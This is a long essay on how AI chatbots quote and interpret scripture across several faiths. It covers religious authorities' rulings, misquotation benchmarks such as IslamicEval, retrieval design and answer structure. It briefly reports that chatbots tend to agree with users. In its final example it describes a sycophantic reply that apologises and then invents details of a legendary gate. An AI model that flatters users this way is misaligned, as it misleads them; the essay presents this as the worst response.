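In January 2026 Egypt's Dar al-Ifta forbade relying independently or entirely on AI for the meaning of Qur'anic verses. Grand Mufti Nazir 'Ayyad told Muslims to consult established commentaries or trusted scholars instead, as Ata reports in *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*. The ruling is narrower than the headline of Aaj TV's *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026), which sounds like a complete ban.

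This ruling covers descriptive questions, such as "What does this verse mean?", as well as normative questions about what to do. It still leaves room for a chatbot that helps the user consult a commentary by reporting what al-Tabari wrote and where. The ruling warns against a chatbot composing its own explanation and presenting it as the meaning of the verse.

'Ayyad himself makes nearly the same distinction in *Resolving Family Issues*, separating access to information from authoritative guidance. He writes that AI can usefully locate texts, summarise scholars' positions, explain terms and translate, but should remain "a servant of knowledge, not an authority over it". His example of the danger is a person who asks about a quarrel, reads that a divorce has taken effect and acts on it, whereas a scholar would first have asked what was said.

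In *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, published on the website of Jordan's fatwa department, al-Sharif (2026) also allows muftis to use AI to gather opinions and index evidence, but argues that it cannot tell a school's preponderant opinion from an outweighed one. Legal manuals often record which opinion their school prefers, so a model can sometimes make this distinction by repeating them. Judging which opinion ought to prevail is a different task, which al-Sharif reserves for a qualified jurist.

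Some evidence supports the worry about reliability. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2026) compared answers from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, with fatwas from Islamic institutions. It found that the model's answers tended to be permissive and to use secondary sources instead of authoritative fatwa collections.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) declares AI permissible by default, on conditions that include honesty, proper documentation and no insults to religions or their symbols, but it doesn't mention interpretation. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* reports that Shia religious leaders in Iran have called AI another tool for Islamic scholars. Most Twelver Shia follow the rulings of a living senior jurist of their choice, so a chatbot that offers "the Shia ruling" should name the jurist who issued it.

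Recitation has its own form of authority. A student recites the Qur'an to a teacher, who corrects mistakes and may grant an *ijaza*, a licence that places the student in a chain of teachers reaching back to Muhammad. An app can help a student practise, but it has no ijaza and can't grant one. *Cabaran Kecerdasan Buatan (AI) dan Kesannya Terhadap Qiraat Al-Qur'an* (Abdelgelil, Tahir and Syed Bidin, 2025) discusses concerns about authenticity when AI is used in this teaching. *The use of artificial intelligence in the creation of electronic Mushafs*, from Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, permits AI-generated recitations that help people memorise the Qur'an and recite it properly, although the same body restricts AI fatwas.

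Judaism has no body whose rulings bind all Jews. Orthodox Jews with a practical question normally ask a rabbi, and the Talmud warns against taking a legal ruling straight from study (Bava Batra 130b). Another passage describes men who memorised rabbinic teachings and recited them on request. The rabbis valued their memories, but said that such men ruin the world when they decide the law from what they recite (Sotah 22a). They are perhaps the closest ancient parallel to a language model. An AI can explain what the *Shulchan Aruch* says about a mixture of meat and milk. But to decide whether a particular pot is still kosher, a rabbi will ask about its size, what was in it and when someone last used it, because the ruling may depend on these details.

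In Catholic teaching, the authentic interpretation of scripture belongs to the church's teaching office, which the pope and bishops exercise. The Second Vatican Council said in 1965 that this office serves the word of God and is not above it. A question about what the Catholic Church teaches on a verse therefore often has a definite answer in a council document or the catechism, and an AI should look there before it quotes a Catholic blogger. But the church has formally defined the meaning of very few individual verses, and Catholic scholars argue about the others.

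On 19 February 2026, Leo XIV urged the priests of Rome to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence" (*Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, 2026). He compared the brain to a muscle that dies without use. He also said that a true homily shares faith, according to *Pope Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies* (Mares, 2026). Neither reason concerns accuracy, so even a perfectly accurate AI homily would fail by this standard. A priest who used AI to find a passage in Augustine would not obviously be going against the pope's advice.

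Many Hindus likewise expect understanding to come through a person. The *Mundaka Upanishad* tells the seeker to go to a teacher who knows the scriptures and is established in Brahman. *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (Anis, 2026) quotes Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk, who says that AI may help with information and insight but "can't actually transmit spirituality".

Human teachers can also fail people. *Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026) describes a family in Chennai whose daughter died in a car crash. A well-known guru told the mother that karma had caused the death. Her sister, who understood the doctrine, thought it was cruel to say so then, and the family turned to ChatGPT, which did not judge them. Critics in the same article reply that chatbots tend to agree with users when a teacher would challenge them. Neither complaint is about misreading the text,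 and the guru's answer may have been quite orthodox.

Some gurus now offer chatbots based on their own teachings, and GitaGPT is presented as a spiritual companion based on the *Bhagavad Gita*. If a chatbot like this speaks in Krishna's voice, a user can't tell which sentences come from the *Gita* and which the model composed. The chatbot should mark the verses it quotes and give their numbers.

Sikhs have had no human Guru since 1708, when, according to Sikh tradition, Guru Gobind Singh passed the office to their scripture, the *Guru Granth Sahib*. The text a Sikh asks about is therefore also the highest authority on Sikh teaching. Learned teachers explain the hymns, and the Akal Takht in Amritsar issues decisions on disputed matters for the community. For a Sikh, an AI that invents a line of this scripture misquotes the Guru as well as a text.

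### Minorities within a tradition

An AI that reports what most adherents believe can leave out smaller communities. Most Christians and Jews would say the Book of Enoch is not in the Bible, but it is in the Bible of the Ethiopian Orthodox Church, which has tens of millions of members, and the New Testament letter of Jude quotes it. An AI asked whether Enoch is in the Bible can give an answer that is correct for everyone by adding one clause: "Not in most Bibles, but the Ethiopian Orthodox Church includes it."

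Who counts as a minority can depend on the country. B. R. Ambedkar, who blamed the Hindu scriptures for caste, became a Buddhist in 1956 and led hundreds of thousands of fellow Dalits, people from the castes once treated as untouchable, into the religion. His book *The Buddha and His Dhamma* questions whether the Buddha originally taught the four noble truths, which most introductions treat as central to Buddhism. Ambedkar's followers are most of India's Buddhists but a small fraction of the world's. A chatbot might reasonably mention his view to a student in Nagpur, where he converted, and leave it out for a student in Bangkok.

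An AI can't list every group in every answer, but it can usually write "most Muslims" instead of "Muslims". It should also check whether the person asking belongs to the smaller group that "most" leaves out. Cantwell Smith's test is whether believers would recognise the account as theirs, and it is most useful here if the believers consulted include some from that smaller group.

### Whether to mention critical scholarship

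Critical scholarship is the study of scripture by the ordinary methods of history and literary analysis, without assuming that the tradition's account of a text is correct. Its conclusions often differ from that account. First Timothy opens with Paul's name, for example, but most critical scholars think someone else wrote it after his death. They point to its vocabulary, the church offices it describes and the difficulty of fitting it into Paul's known travels. Defenders of Paul's authorship reply that he may have used a secretary and may have travelled more than Acts records.

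A churchgoer might ask, "What does Paul say in 1 Timothy about women teaching?" People disagree about whether the answer should mention the dispute over who wrote the letter.

One argument for mentioning critical scholarship is that believers are entitled to the same facts as everyone else. An AI that gives historians' views to users who seem secular, but withholds them from users who seem devout, is deciding for the devout what they can bear. People who learn of the dispute later may feel it was hidden from them. Many critical scholars are themselves believers, so their work is not always an attack from outside the faith. In 1993 the Pontifical Biblical Commission, which advises the Vatican, called the historical-critical method indispensable for the scientific study of ancient texts. Some pastors also told Barna that they want scholarly disagreement cited.

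A churchgoer who asks what a letter attributed to Paul says has not asked who wrote it, and an unrequested note on authorship can sound like a correction. If an AI adds that note whenever a Christian asks about Paul, but never tells a secular student who asks about authorship how conservative scholars reply, it is treating one side's assumptions as neutral. Some critical conclusions also depend on assumptions that believers reject, such as the assumption that Daniel can't contain genuine prophecy. Scholars change their minds too, so an AI that presents a theory about the sources of Genesis as settled may be repeating the consensus of forty years ago.

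Both sides are right about some questions. If the user asks who wrote a text, when it was written, or whether an event happened, the historians' view is part of the answer, whatever the user believes. If the user asks what a passage says or how a church understands it, the answer can usually leave out authorship unless the conclusion depends on it. Someone who argues that Paul contradicted himself, because he accepted women who prophesied in 1 Corinthians and forbade women to teach in 1 Timothy, needs to know that he may not have written both letters. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that CEFE AI's researchers propose a similar test of relevance for when AI should mention religion unasked.

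Careful wording avoids much of the difficulty. "First Timothy 2:12 does not permit a woman to teach" is accurate whoever wrote the letter, whereas "Paul forbade women to teach" implies that Paul wrote it, and "a later writer forbade women to teach, using Paul's name" implies that he didn't. A chatbot that uses the first wording hasn't misled the churchgoer, and it can explain the dispute in full if the churchgoer then asks, "Did Paul really write that?"

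### Names, titles and formulas of respect

Believers may notice disrespectful wording before a factual error. Muslims customarily write "peace be upon him" after Muhammad's name, and Shia Muslims use a similar formula for the Imams. Observant Jews avoid pronouncing the four-letter name of God and often write "G-d" in English. Many also dislike "Old Testament", because it implies a newer one, and prefer "Hebrew Bible" or "Tanakh". Sikhs call a page of the *Guru Granth Sahib* an *ang*, or limb, because they regard the book as a living Guru. Hindus may object to a sentence that calls the *Mahabharata* mythology and the Bible scripture.

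An AI can follow most of these conventions without endorsing anything. "Ang 1", for example, is just how people cite Sikh scripture. Formulas of blessing are harder, because "peace be upon him" is a prayer. An AI can reasonably use it with a Muslim who does, and write "Muhammad" in a reply to a history student. Writing "Jesus" instead of "Christ" avoids a similar small problem, since "Christ" means the Messiah and most Jews do not believe he was.

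An AI should not alter a quotation to show respect. It should keep the blessing after Muhammad's name when quoting a printed hadith that includes it, and should not add the blessing when quoting a historian who omits it. An answer about the divine name in Exodus 3:15 needs to include the four Hebrew consonants, usually written YHWH in English, and can add that Jews traditionally read "Adonai" ("my Lord") in their place.

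## Quoting scripture word for word

Chatbots also alter quotations by accident. A reader can correct a wrong word in a real verse by looking up the original, but an invented verse has no original to look up. It therefore helps to separate these kinds of error before counting them.

### Four kinds of error

In December 2024 the developer Ben Kaiser asked eleven language models to recite passages from the King James Version (KJV) and the New International Version (NIV). Their mistakes include an example of each main kind:

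| Kind of error | Request | What the model wrote | The problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misquotation | Obadiah 16, NIV | "As you have drunk on my holy hill" (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | The NIV has "Just as you drank on my holy hill". |
| Fabrication | Obadiah 16, NIV | A prediction that the people of Tahpanhes, a city in Egypt, "will be destroyed and laid waste" (Llama 3.1 8B) | The Bible has no such verse. |
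| Wrong reference | Obadiah 16, NIV | "For the day of the Lord is near for all nations", and so on (Llama 3.3 70B) | This is verse 15, with an extra "For". |
| Blended translation | John 3:16, NIV | "his one and only begotten Son" (Llama 3.3 70B) | The NIV has "one and only Son", and the KJV has "only begotten Son". |

Some answers combine several kinds of error. In 2 Chronicles 11:14 the Levites leave their land for Judah and Jerusalem because King Jeroboam has barred them from serving as priests. Gemini 1.5 Flash copied the first half of the verse correctly, then made up the Levites' reason for leaving, "for their bread was not found". Kaiser also asked for Lamentations 3:19–24. Llama 3.1 8B began with verse 1 instead and strayed from the wording in verse 2. A few lines later it was quoting Job 7:5, about flesh "clothed with worms and clods of dust". Both books contain long laments by a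 man who thinks God has turned against him, so a reader who knew neither might not notice the switch.

Kaiser's test had only six prompts, and one of them asked for a reference instead of a quotation. Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024) notes that he set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token. Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all six prompts. Ten of the eleven models reproduced all of Romans 6, but only three got the single verse from Obadiah right. Romans 6 is much longer, but people quote it far more often.

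All eleven models are now out of date, so these results are mainly useful as examples of what can go wrong.

### Counting the wrong words

Engineers who test speech recognition use a measure called word error rate, which also works for quotations. It compares a quotation with the true text, called the reference, and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

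Obadiah 16 has 28 words in the NIV. Gemini 1.5 Pro's version omits "Just", adds "have" and replaces "drank" with "drunk". Three changes in 28 words give an error rate of about 11%, although the meaning is the same.

Llama 3.1 8B, the one model that failed on Romans 6, had a much lower error rate there. Its version differs from the KJV's 484 words by nine changes, or under 2%. The model wrote "in Christ Jesus our Lord" where the KJV has "through Jesus Christ our Lord". The model's wording is closer to the Greek, but it is still wrong as a quotation from the KJV. Another change affects the sense. Paul tells his readers not to let sin rule their bodies so that they "obey it in the lusts thereof", but the model wrote "obey the same", which leaves out the lusts.

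In 1631 the royal printers in London published what became known as the Wicked Bible, which left "not" out of Exodus 20:14, so that it read "Thou shalt commit adultery". Leaving out one of the verse's five words gives a word error rate of 20%. One missing word gives a rate of 0.2% in a passage as long as Romans 6, and about 0.0001% in a Bible of nearly 800,000 words. The mistake would hardly change an average over many verses, though it reverses a commandment. Anyone who reports a word error rate should also report how many quotations matched exactly, and check separately for changes to "not", names and numbers.

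The measure can also count a correct recitation as wrong. Muslims often begin with the *basmala*, "In the name of God, the Merciful, the Compassionate", which has four words in Arabic. The first verse of chapter 112, "Say, He is God, One", also has four. If somebody recites both and a program compares the recitation with that verse alone, the program will count four insertions and report an error rate of 100%. *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026) describes a scoring method for Qur'an recitation that treats the opening formulas as separate units, and tests whether a program recognises them as harmless.

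### How often models misquote the Bible

The best-known figures come from Bobby Gruenewald, founder and chief executive of YouVersion, a non-profit whose Bible apps have had more than a billion downloads. In Christian Today's *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder*, he says that the best model "misquotes Scripture at least 15% of the time", even with the most popular translations, and that the rate is as high as 60% for some models.

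Gruenewald counts a wrong comma or a slightly different word as an error, because translators choose every word and punctuation mark with care. In that interview, he did not name the models or say how many verses YouVersion tested or what the prompts were.

A model that misquotes 15% of verses may still get nearly every word right. The average verse in the KJV has about 25 words. If a model's errors were independent of one another, it would misquote 15% of such verses by getting only about one word in 150 wrong, and 60% by getting about one word in 27 wrong.

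Kaiser's results suggest that the errors are not spread evenly. If a model had an 85% chance of getting each verse right, its chance of reproducing all 23 verses of Romans 6 would be 0.85^23, or about 2%, yet ten of the eleven models did so. Either the errors cluster in less familiar passages, or YouVersion used a much stricter standard than Kaiser did, or both.

Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who uses chatbots for Bible study, has had a better experience. In *How to set up your LLM as a Bible study tutor*, he calls their quotations "stunningly accurate". The worst mistakes he noticed were bad punctuation at the end of a verse and, once, a missing parenthetical clause. YouVersion would count both as misquotations, so the two men may disagree more about what counts as a misquotation than about how models perform. Sanger may also have missed some errors.

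YouVersion has decided not to put an open chatbot in its app. According to *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), a German report on a later interview, YouVersion built a prototype several years ago but did not trust it enough to release it. Gruenewald added that users tend to give spiritual authority to whatever they read in a Bible app, and that people in a mental health crisis need a trained person. The app does use AI for search. Someone looking for comfort in grief gets more suitable verses than a keyword search would find, and the words shown come from the Bible text itself.

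In that later interview, Christianity Today's *YouVersion’s Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026), Gruenewald warned that chatbots could undo the work of Bible translators for a generation. He worries that small errors will build up over the years, as they did when scribes copied manuscripts. The comparison is only partly right, because anyone can still check a chatbot's quotation against a printed Bible. But people post chatbot answers online, and the next models may learn from them.

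YouVersion is working with developers and AI companies on benchmarks for Bible quotation, but does not seem to have published one. Other recent tests measure something easier. *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026) tested 46 models and found that they answer multiple-choice Bible questions very well, and better than people do. But a model can pick the right answer from a list without being able to recite the verse. The hadith questions by Abdelaal and colleagues include 1,000 that ask for a missing word, which is closer to quotation but tests only one word at a time. There seems to be no published figure for how often the newest models misquote the Bible, so anyone who repeats the 15% should say whose figure it is and that it counts errors in commas.

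### IslamicEval

Researchers have published much more detail about quotations in Arabic. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task, a kind of contest in which several teams work on the same data. The organisers asked six models 251 questions about Islam and told them to cite evidence from the Qur'an and hadith, which produced about 1,500 answers.

Specialists in Islamic studies then highlighted each passage of model output that seemed to be meant as a verse or a hadith. They labelled each one correct or incorrect, checking hadith against the six main Sunni collections. For an incorrect passage they supplied the real text, or wrote "wrong" if they could not find a valid correction.

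A single error made a whole quotation incorrect. Wrong vowel marks and incomplete verses counted as errors, but missing vowel marks did not. Penalising incomplete verses makes sense because a verse like Qur'an 4:43 tells believers "do not approach prayer" and only then adds "while you are drunk". But the rule also penalises a model that quotes half of a long verse without distorting its meaning. The specialists did not check chapter or hadith numbers, so a real verse with the wrong number counted as correct. Only one person labelled each answer, which the organisers acknowledge may have let some mistakes through.

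Accuracy varied widely among the six models. ALLaM, an Arabic-focused model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), got 84% of its 1,104 verses and 59% of its 654 hadith right. Llama 3.1 8B got 5% of its verses and three of its 564 hadith right. All six models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and much larger ones would probably do better.

The organisers tested one model with and without retrieval, which gave it access to stored texts. The model was a version of Google's Gemma 2 that the developers of Fanar, an Arabic AI system, had trained further. Retrieval raised its accuracy from 65% to 82% for verses and from 38% to 63% for hadith. But with retrieval the model also quoted three times as many verses, so the number of incorrect verses rose from about 190 to about 294, and answers contained more of them on average. The number of incorrect hadith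 fell from about 230 to about 172.

Thirteen teams took part in the final phase. Five built programs to find, check or correct the quotations in the models' answers, and the other eight worked on searching for passages that answer a question.

The organisers scored how well programs found quotations with the F1 score, which penalises both wrongly marked passages and missed quotations. It combines precision, the share of marked passages that are quotations, with recall, the share of quotations that the program marks. If an answer contains 16 quotations and a program marks ten passages, eight of which are quotations, its precision is 8/10, or 80%, and its recall is 8/16, or 50%. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 62% here. IslamicEval applied this measure to individual characters, so a program that marked most of a verse got partial credit.

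| Subtask | Measure | Best score | Score with no real work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the quotations | F1 | 90.06% (Burhan AI) | 36.17%, by marking nothing |
| Say whether each is correct | Accuracy | 89.82% (TCE) | 70.00%, by calling them all correct |
| Restore the true text | Exact matches | 68.18% (HUMAIN) | 67.52%, by calling them all impossible to correct |

As the last row shows, a program that gave up on every incorrect quotation would have finished less than one point behind the winner and ahead of the only other team, which scored 66.56%. This is because about two thirds of the incorrect quotations had no valid correction. Most of the models' errors in this set were fabrications or quotations so garbled that a specialist could not identify the source passage.

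A program that always gives up does not help someone who wants the real verse, but one that corrects too eagerly may replace an invented hadith with the nearest real one. The user then gets an authentic text that may not support the model's claim. The third subtask's single score does not distinguish this error from a failure to restore a real verse. The organisers concluded that preventing errors while the model is writing, for example by retrieval, is better than correcting them afterwards.

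TCE's program for checking quotations looked up each quotation before using a language model to judge it. It required a word-for-word match for the Qur'an and applied a looser standard to hadith. A newer Arabic model, *Jais 2* (2026), scored 81.38% on a version of the same subtask, close to the best multilingual models in that comparison. That version also required classifying the text as a verse or a hadith, so the score is not directly comparable with TCE's.

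The 2026 edition deals with some of the gaps. According to IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?*, it labels four kinds of fragment separately: the verse, the hadith's wording, its chain of narrators and the source the model gives for it. A program can now detect when a model quotes a hadith correctly but gives the wrong collection or an invented chain. Magdy (2026), in *Call for Participation*, lists the subtasks as finding the fragments, judging them, correcting the verses and hadith, and deciding whether each citation is relevant to the question. Teams could use only models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. They had to submit their results by 1 August 2026, but the organisers do not appear to have published the scores yet.

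### Declining to give a correction

Every program in IslamicEval 2025 had to give an answer for every quotation. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, a paper on the website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, add the option of abstention. Their method works like this:

1. Collect seven outputs for the same quotation, some that other researchers had released and some from new runs of models from different families.
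2. Measure how far the outputs disagree with the majority.
3. If the disagreement is above a set threshold, abstain. Otherwise give the majority's answer.

The threshold has to be low enough to catch most errors without rejecting nearly everything. The researchers set aside part of the data to choose it, and used a cautious estimate of the error rate at each setting. If the program makes three errors in 50 answers, the observed rate is 6%, but a program with a true rate of nearly 15% would do that well by luck about one time in twenty. The researchers used the higher figure, known as a Clopper–Pearson bound, and made it stricter because they had tried several thresholds and one might look good by chance.

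They tested the method on restoring the true text, the subtask where the teams did worst. When it abstained on 14% of the quotations, its accuracy on the rest was higher than the reference score from the contest's leaderboard. When it abstained on 44%, its accuracy on the rest reached 94%. At that rate, out of 100 incorrect quotations, it would decline 44, handle about 53 correctly and get about three wrong.

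The comparison with the leaderboard is loose because the researchers did not have the labels for the contest's test set and used the smaller development set instead. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that a quotation is accurate, since all seven outputs could repeat a popular misquotation that several models may have learned from the internet. Looking the passage up avoids that problem, so voting seems most useful when a program cannot tell which passage a model was trying to quote.

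### Printing the stored text

A developer can prevent most errors in wording by never letting the model write the quotation. The whole process has six steps:

1. Store a fixed edition, such as the NIV or a printed Qur'an in the version of Hafs, with the number of every verse.
2. When a user asks a question, find the verse by its number, or by a search if the user knows only the topic or a few words.
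3. Have the model write its explanation with a marker, such as "John 3:16, NIV", where the quotation belongs. Other software then replaces the marker with the stored text.
4. Search the finished answer for anything else that looks like a quotation, and compare it with the stored edition.
5. Print the name of the edition next to the quotation.
6. If a quotation has no match, remove it and tell the user that the system could not find the passage.

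The fourth step catches verses that the model quotes from memory despite its instructions, and it should require an exact match. Many programs use approximate matching, which scores how similar two texts are and accepts any pair above some threshold. This can help find the verse that a model meant, but it shouldn't be used to approve the wording. On one common measure, the Wicked Bible's "Thou shalt commit adultery" is 93% similar to the real commandment, so a program that accepted anything above 90% would approve it.

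An exact match still has to ignore some differences. Curly and straight quotation marks are interchangeable, and so are line breaks and spaces. Arabic vowel marks need more care. Many writers leave them out, so it is better to follow IslamicEval's rule, under which a missing mark is acceptable and a wrong one is an error. A program that deleted all the marks before comparing would treat *arjulakum* and *arjulikum* in Qur'an 5:6 as the same word, even though the dispute over washing or wiping the feet is about those two readings.

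Hadith are harder to match because narrators often passed on the same report in different words. A program that compares a quotation with only one collection may reject a version found in another. It should search every collection it holds and name the one that contains the wording.

When the system cannot find a verse, it should name the edition it searched, as in "I could not find this verse in the NIV", because other editions differ. It can add the closest real verse, as long as it makes clear that this is only a suggestion.

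### Permission to use a translation

Most modern Bible translations are under copyright, so a developer may not be free to store one or show it to a model. API.Bible supplies Bible texts to apps and websites. Its *Express Licensing FAQs* allow developers to put public-domain texts in a model's prompt, but not copyrighted translations, even those under a Creative Commons licence. API.Bible's *What If I Want to Train AI With a Copyright Bible?* adds that developers need written consent before they train a model on any text from the service.

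This rules out ordinary retrieval, in which the model reads the passage before it answers. The markers described above are still possible, because the same rules allow verse references in prompts. The model can write "John 3:16, NIV" without seeing the NIV, and the app can then display the verse. But the model has to explain a text it has not been shown. For example, it may discuss the word "begotten" directly below a translation that doesn't contain it.

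Other licensors are more permissive. Biblica (2026), which owns the copyright in the NIV, lets licensed developers train AI systems on its material and display limited quotations in AI answers, under the terms of their agreements. YouVersion (2026) began offering developers free access to the texts and tools behind its own app, so they can display the Bible in many versions and languages.

Gruenewald has also said that if models could quote the Bible consistently, YouVersion would help AI companies get access to reliable texts. But a model can quote more reliably if it has a reliable text, so it might make more sense to provide access first.

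Licensing can affect which Bible translation people read. A developer who can't get permission for the NIV may use the KJV, which is out of copyright in most countries, or the Berean Standard Bible, a modern translation in the public domain. Either is reasonable if the app names it, because a user who owns an NIV could otherwise take the difference in wording for a mistake.

### Errors that remain after retrieval

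A system can quote a verse accurately but choose one that doesn't answer the question. In the other half of IslamicEval 2025, eight teams built programs to find passages in the Qur'an and al-Bukhari's hadith collection that answer a question. The best team's mean average precision was 0.34, where 1 means that a program always puts the right passages at the top of its list. Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about which passages answer a question. The specialists who judged the passages had agreement scores of only 0.28 for the Qur'an and 0.24 for hadith, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

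Misleading extracts can also pass an exact-match check. A program would find the words "There is no God" in Psalm 14:1, but the verse attributes them to a fool. A developer can reduce this risk by displaying the whole verse whenever the model quotes part of it, though sometimes the necessary context is in the next verse. Developers need other methods to check whether a correctly quoted text supports the explanation around it.

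Users also bring false quotations. *Visual Sanad* (2026) tested whether image-reading models would accept false Qur'anic citations in pictures. Strong models could do the task, but many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tended to call the false citations valid. A system should therefore look up the user's quotations as well as its own.

Many languages may have no translation that the system is allowed to store. The model then has to translate the verse itself, with no stored text to check the result against. The model should leave out the quotation marks and label the sentence as its own translation.

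Finally, the stored text may be wrong. If a developer had stored the Wicked Bible, its misprint "Thou shalt commit adultery" would have passed every check. Proofreaders have gone over the major printed editions many times, but a file copied from a website may have lost a line or a vowel mark. A developer should get the text from its publisher and compare it with a second copy before relying on it. Even a flawless copy contains only one edition's choice among the variant readings.

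## What to include in an answer

A system with a good collection of stored texts can hold far more material about a verse than most people want to read, so the developer has to decide how much an answer should include and what should come first.

### A default order

For most descriptive questions, this order works well:

1. A direct answer.
2. The words of the source, with a reference and the name of the translation or edition.
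3. The status of the source, for example scripture, a hadith with a certain grade, or one commentator's opinion.
4. The main readings, each with the name of someone who holds it.
5. The limits, meaning what the source leaves open or what the system could not check.

Suppose someone asks whether the Qur'an says that Jesus died on the cross. An AI could reply:

> No. Qur'an 4:157 says, "They did not kill him, nor did they crucify him, though it was made to appear like that to them" (Abdel Haleem's translation). The verse does not explain how it "was made to appear" that he died. The well-known story that another man died in his place comes from commentary, not the Qur'an. Most classical commentators, including al-Tabari, accepted some version of it. Ahmadis believe that Jesus survived the cross.

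The main reason for this order is that people stop reading partway through. Someone who stops after the first word of this reply has a correct answer, and someone who reads two sentences also has the evidence for it. If the background came first, neither reader would get the answer or the evidence.

Traditional commentaries do the opposite and put the text first, so that readers see the words before anyone's opinion of them. This order has some merit when the direct answer is itself an interpretation. If the AI answers "Does the Qur'an forbid beer?" with only "yes", it sides with three Sunni schools against Abu Hanifa. It can instead begin with "Most Muslim jurists say so", which is both direct and accurate.

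If a fact would change how a reader takes the first sentence of an answer, it belongs in that sentence, even if it would normally come later. For example, if every critic calls a hadith forged, an answer that begins "Muhammad told his followers to..." and mentions the forgery three sentences later misleads anyone who stops reading early.

### When one line is enough

A fair test for leaving out a detail is whether the person would feel misled if they learned it later. If someone asks which Gospel has the parable of the Good Samaritan, "Luke, in chapter 10" is enough. But someone who asks whether 1 John 5:7 mentions the Trinity and hears only "yes" might feel misled, because the Trinitarian wording is missing from the early Greek manuscripts.

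An AI can usually answer follow-up questions briefly, because it has already named the translation. A voice assistant can usually keep its answers short too, because listeners can't skim. It can give the direct answer with its reference and offer to say more.

### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for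 themselves.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules. The new rulebook has little guidance on layout, so the order and length of an answer are now largely matters of judgment.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version of the Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the more detailed rules in the October 2025 version are still a reasonable guide to OpenAI's aims, though not to its current wording. In that version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions from reliable evidence. On moral questions, they should generally give context without taking a stance, but say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where several perspectives exist, they should present the strongest arguments for each and give each attention in proportion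 to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

The most widely accepted claim about scripture may not be the one with the most evidence. Hundreds of millions of Jews, Christians and Muslims believe that Moses received or wrote the Torah, while most historians think that several authors wrote it over centuries. An answer about who wrote the Torah would be mostly about Moses if it went by acceptance, and mostly about the later authors if it went by the evidence historians use. The 2025 version did not explain how to weigh acceptance against evidence. The wording of the question helps more, because someone who asks "Who do Jews believe wrote the Torah?" wants to know something different from someone who asks "Who wrote the Torah?"

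According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), tone and style can shift with hints in the conversation, but only an explicit instruction should override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. An AI may therefore adjust its tone for a user who seems devout, but it should still give the same facts. OpenAI adds that the Model Spec is partly a target that its models do not yet fully meet.

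In the same month, OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth" and that this role belongs to individuals, religious leaders and congregations, in a passage quoted by Christian Today. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that treating chatbots as religious authorities could be a safety risk, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Against Treating AI Chatbots as Religious Authorities* (2026).

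That rule is sensible for the question of whether Jesus rose from the dead. But a developer who applied it too broadly might also stop a chatbot from stating facts that no congregation has to decide, such as that a verse does not exist or that a priest in Munich wrote a marginal note in 1785.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases. Many questions about scripture are difficult in this way, with no obvious answer.

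### A verse that does not exist

A user writes, "My grandmother's favourite Bible verse was 'This too shall pass'. What was happening when Paul wrote it?" The sentence is not in the Bible, but a model can easily produce a plausible setting for it. A bad reply would say that Paul wrote it in 2 Corinthians to comfort a church in trouble. A good one would be:

> "This too shall pass" isn't in the Bible, though many people think it is. It seems to come from medieval Persian stories. Paul says something similar in 2 Corinthians 4:18: "the things which are seen are temporal; but the things which are not seen are eternal" (King James Version).

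The 2025 Model Spec says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, so the AI has to correct the mistake even though the user asked about something else. The Spec doesn't specify how to make the correction. The user may be choosing words for a funeral, and the real verse would help them more than a paragraph on misattribution.

Many people have written about this mistake, so the AI can safely say "isn't in the Bible" instead of only reporting that its search found nothing.

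### A user who insists on a wrong reading

In Matthew 19:24 Jesus says that it is easier for a camel to go through the eye of a needle than for a rich man to enter the kingdom of God. According to a popular explanation, the Needle's Eye was a low gate in Jerusalem that a camel could pass through only on its knees and without its load. A user preparing a talk asks about the gate, and the AI says there is no good evidence for it. The user replies that the AI is wrong and that their pastor has stood in the gate.

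The worst response is an apology followed by a description of the gate. Repeating the first answer more firmly is better, but it ignores the pastor. The AI could say:

> Your pastor may well have stood in the Needle's Eye, because guides in Jerusalem show visitors a small opening with that name. But I know of no evidence that the city had a gate called that in Jesus's time, and the gate explanation of his saying seems to be medieval. The disciples also react as if Jesus had described something impossible, asking "Who then can be saved?" (Matthew 19:25, King James Version).

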